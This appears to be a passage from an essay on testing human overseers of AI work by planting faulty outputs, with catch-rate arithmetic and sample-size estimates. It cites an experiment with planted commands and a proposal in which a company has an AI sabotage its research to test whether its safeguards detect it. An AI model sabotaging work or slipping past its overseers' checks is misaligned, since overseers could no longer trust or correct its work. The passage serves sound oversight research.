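An organisation can measure what its overseers do by planting errors in their ordinary work. Airport security services do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. For AI work, an expert would prepare faulty outputs, and someone other than the overseer would mix them in at random. The organisation would have to make sure that approving a faulty output caused no harm, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that testers saw.

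Planting both easy and hard errors would help to show why overseers miss them. Suppose an overseer catches 60 of 100 planted errors that anyone who carried out the relevant checklist item would notice, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. Follow-through is then about 0.6. If the same overseer catches 30 of 100 errors that take judgement to recognise, and is equally likely to carry out both kinds of item, item accuracy on the harder errors is about 0.5, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Low follow-through would call for a lighter workload or fewer items, and low item accuracy would call for better instructions or an expert.

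A hundred planted errors would give each catch rate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A developer who answers 200 permission requests a day, with an error planted in one of every 50, would see a hundred errors in five working weeks. An overseer who approves one research plan a week would take far too long to test this way, so an organisation would have to combine results from many overseers.

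Anthropic's experiment comes closest to testing this method, but each tester saw only one planted command, so it could not show whether planting errors regularly, and telling people when they miss one, would keep them alert. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a related exercise in 2026, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the exercise mainly tests automated safeguards, but a company could also record whether the people who approve the work notice anything.

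Overseers who are tested with planted errors may learn to recognise them and check everything else less carefully. These tests also show little about whether overseers would catch faults that nobody thought to plant, so the best source of new test errors is probably the organisation's record of real faults that its overseers missed.
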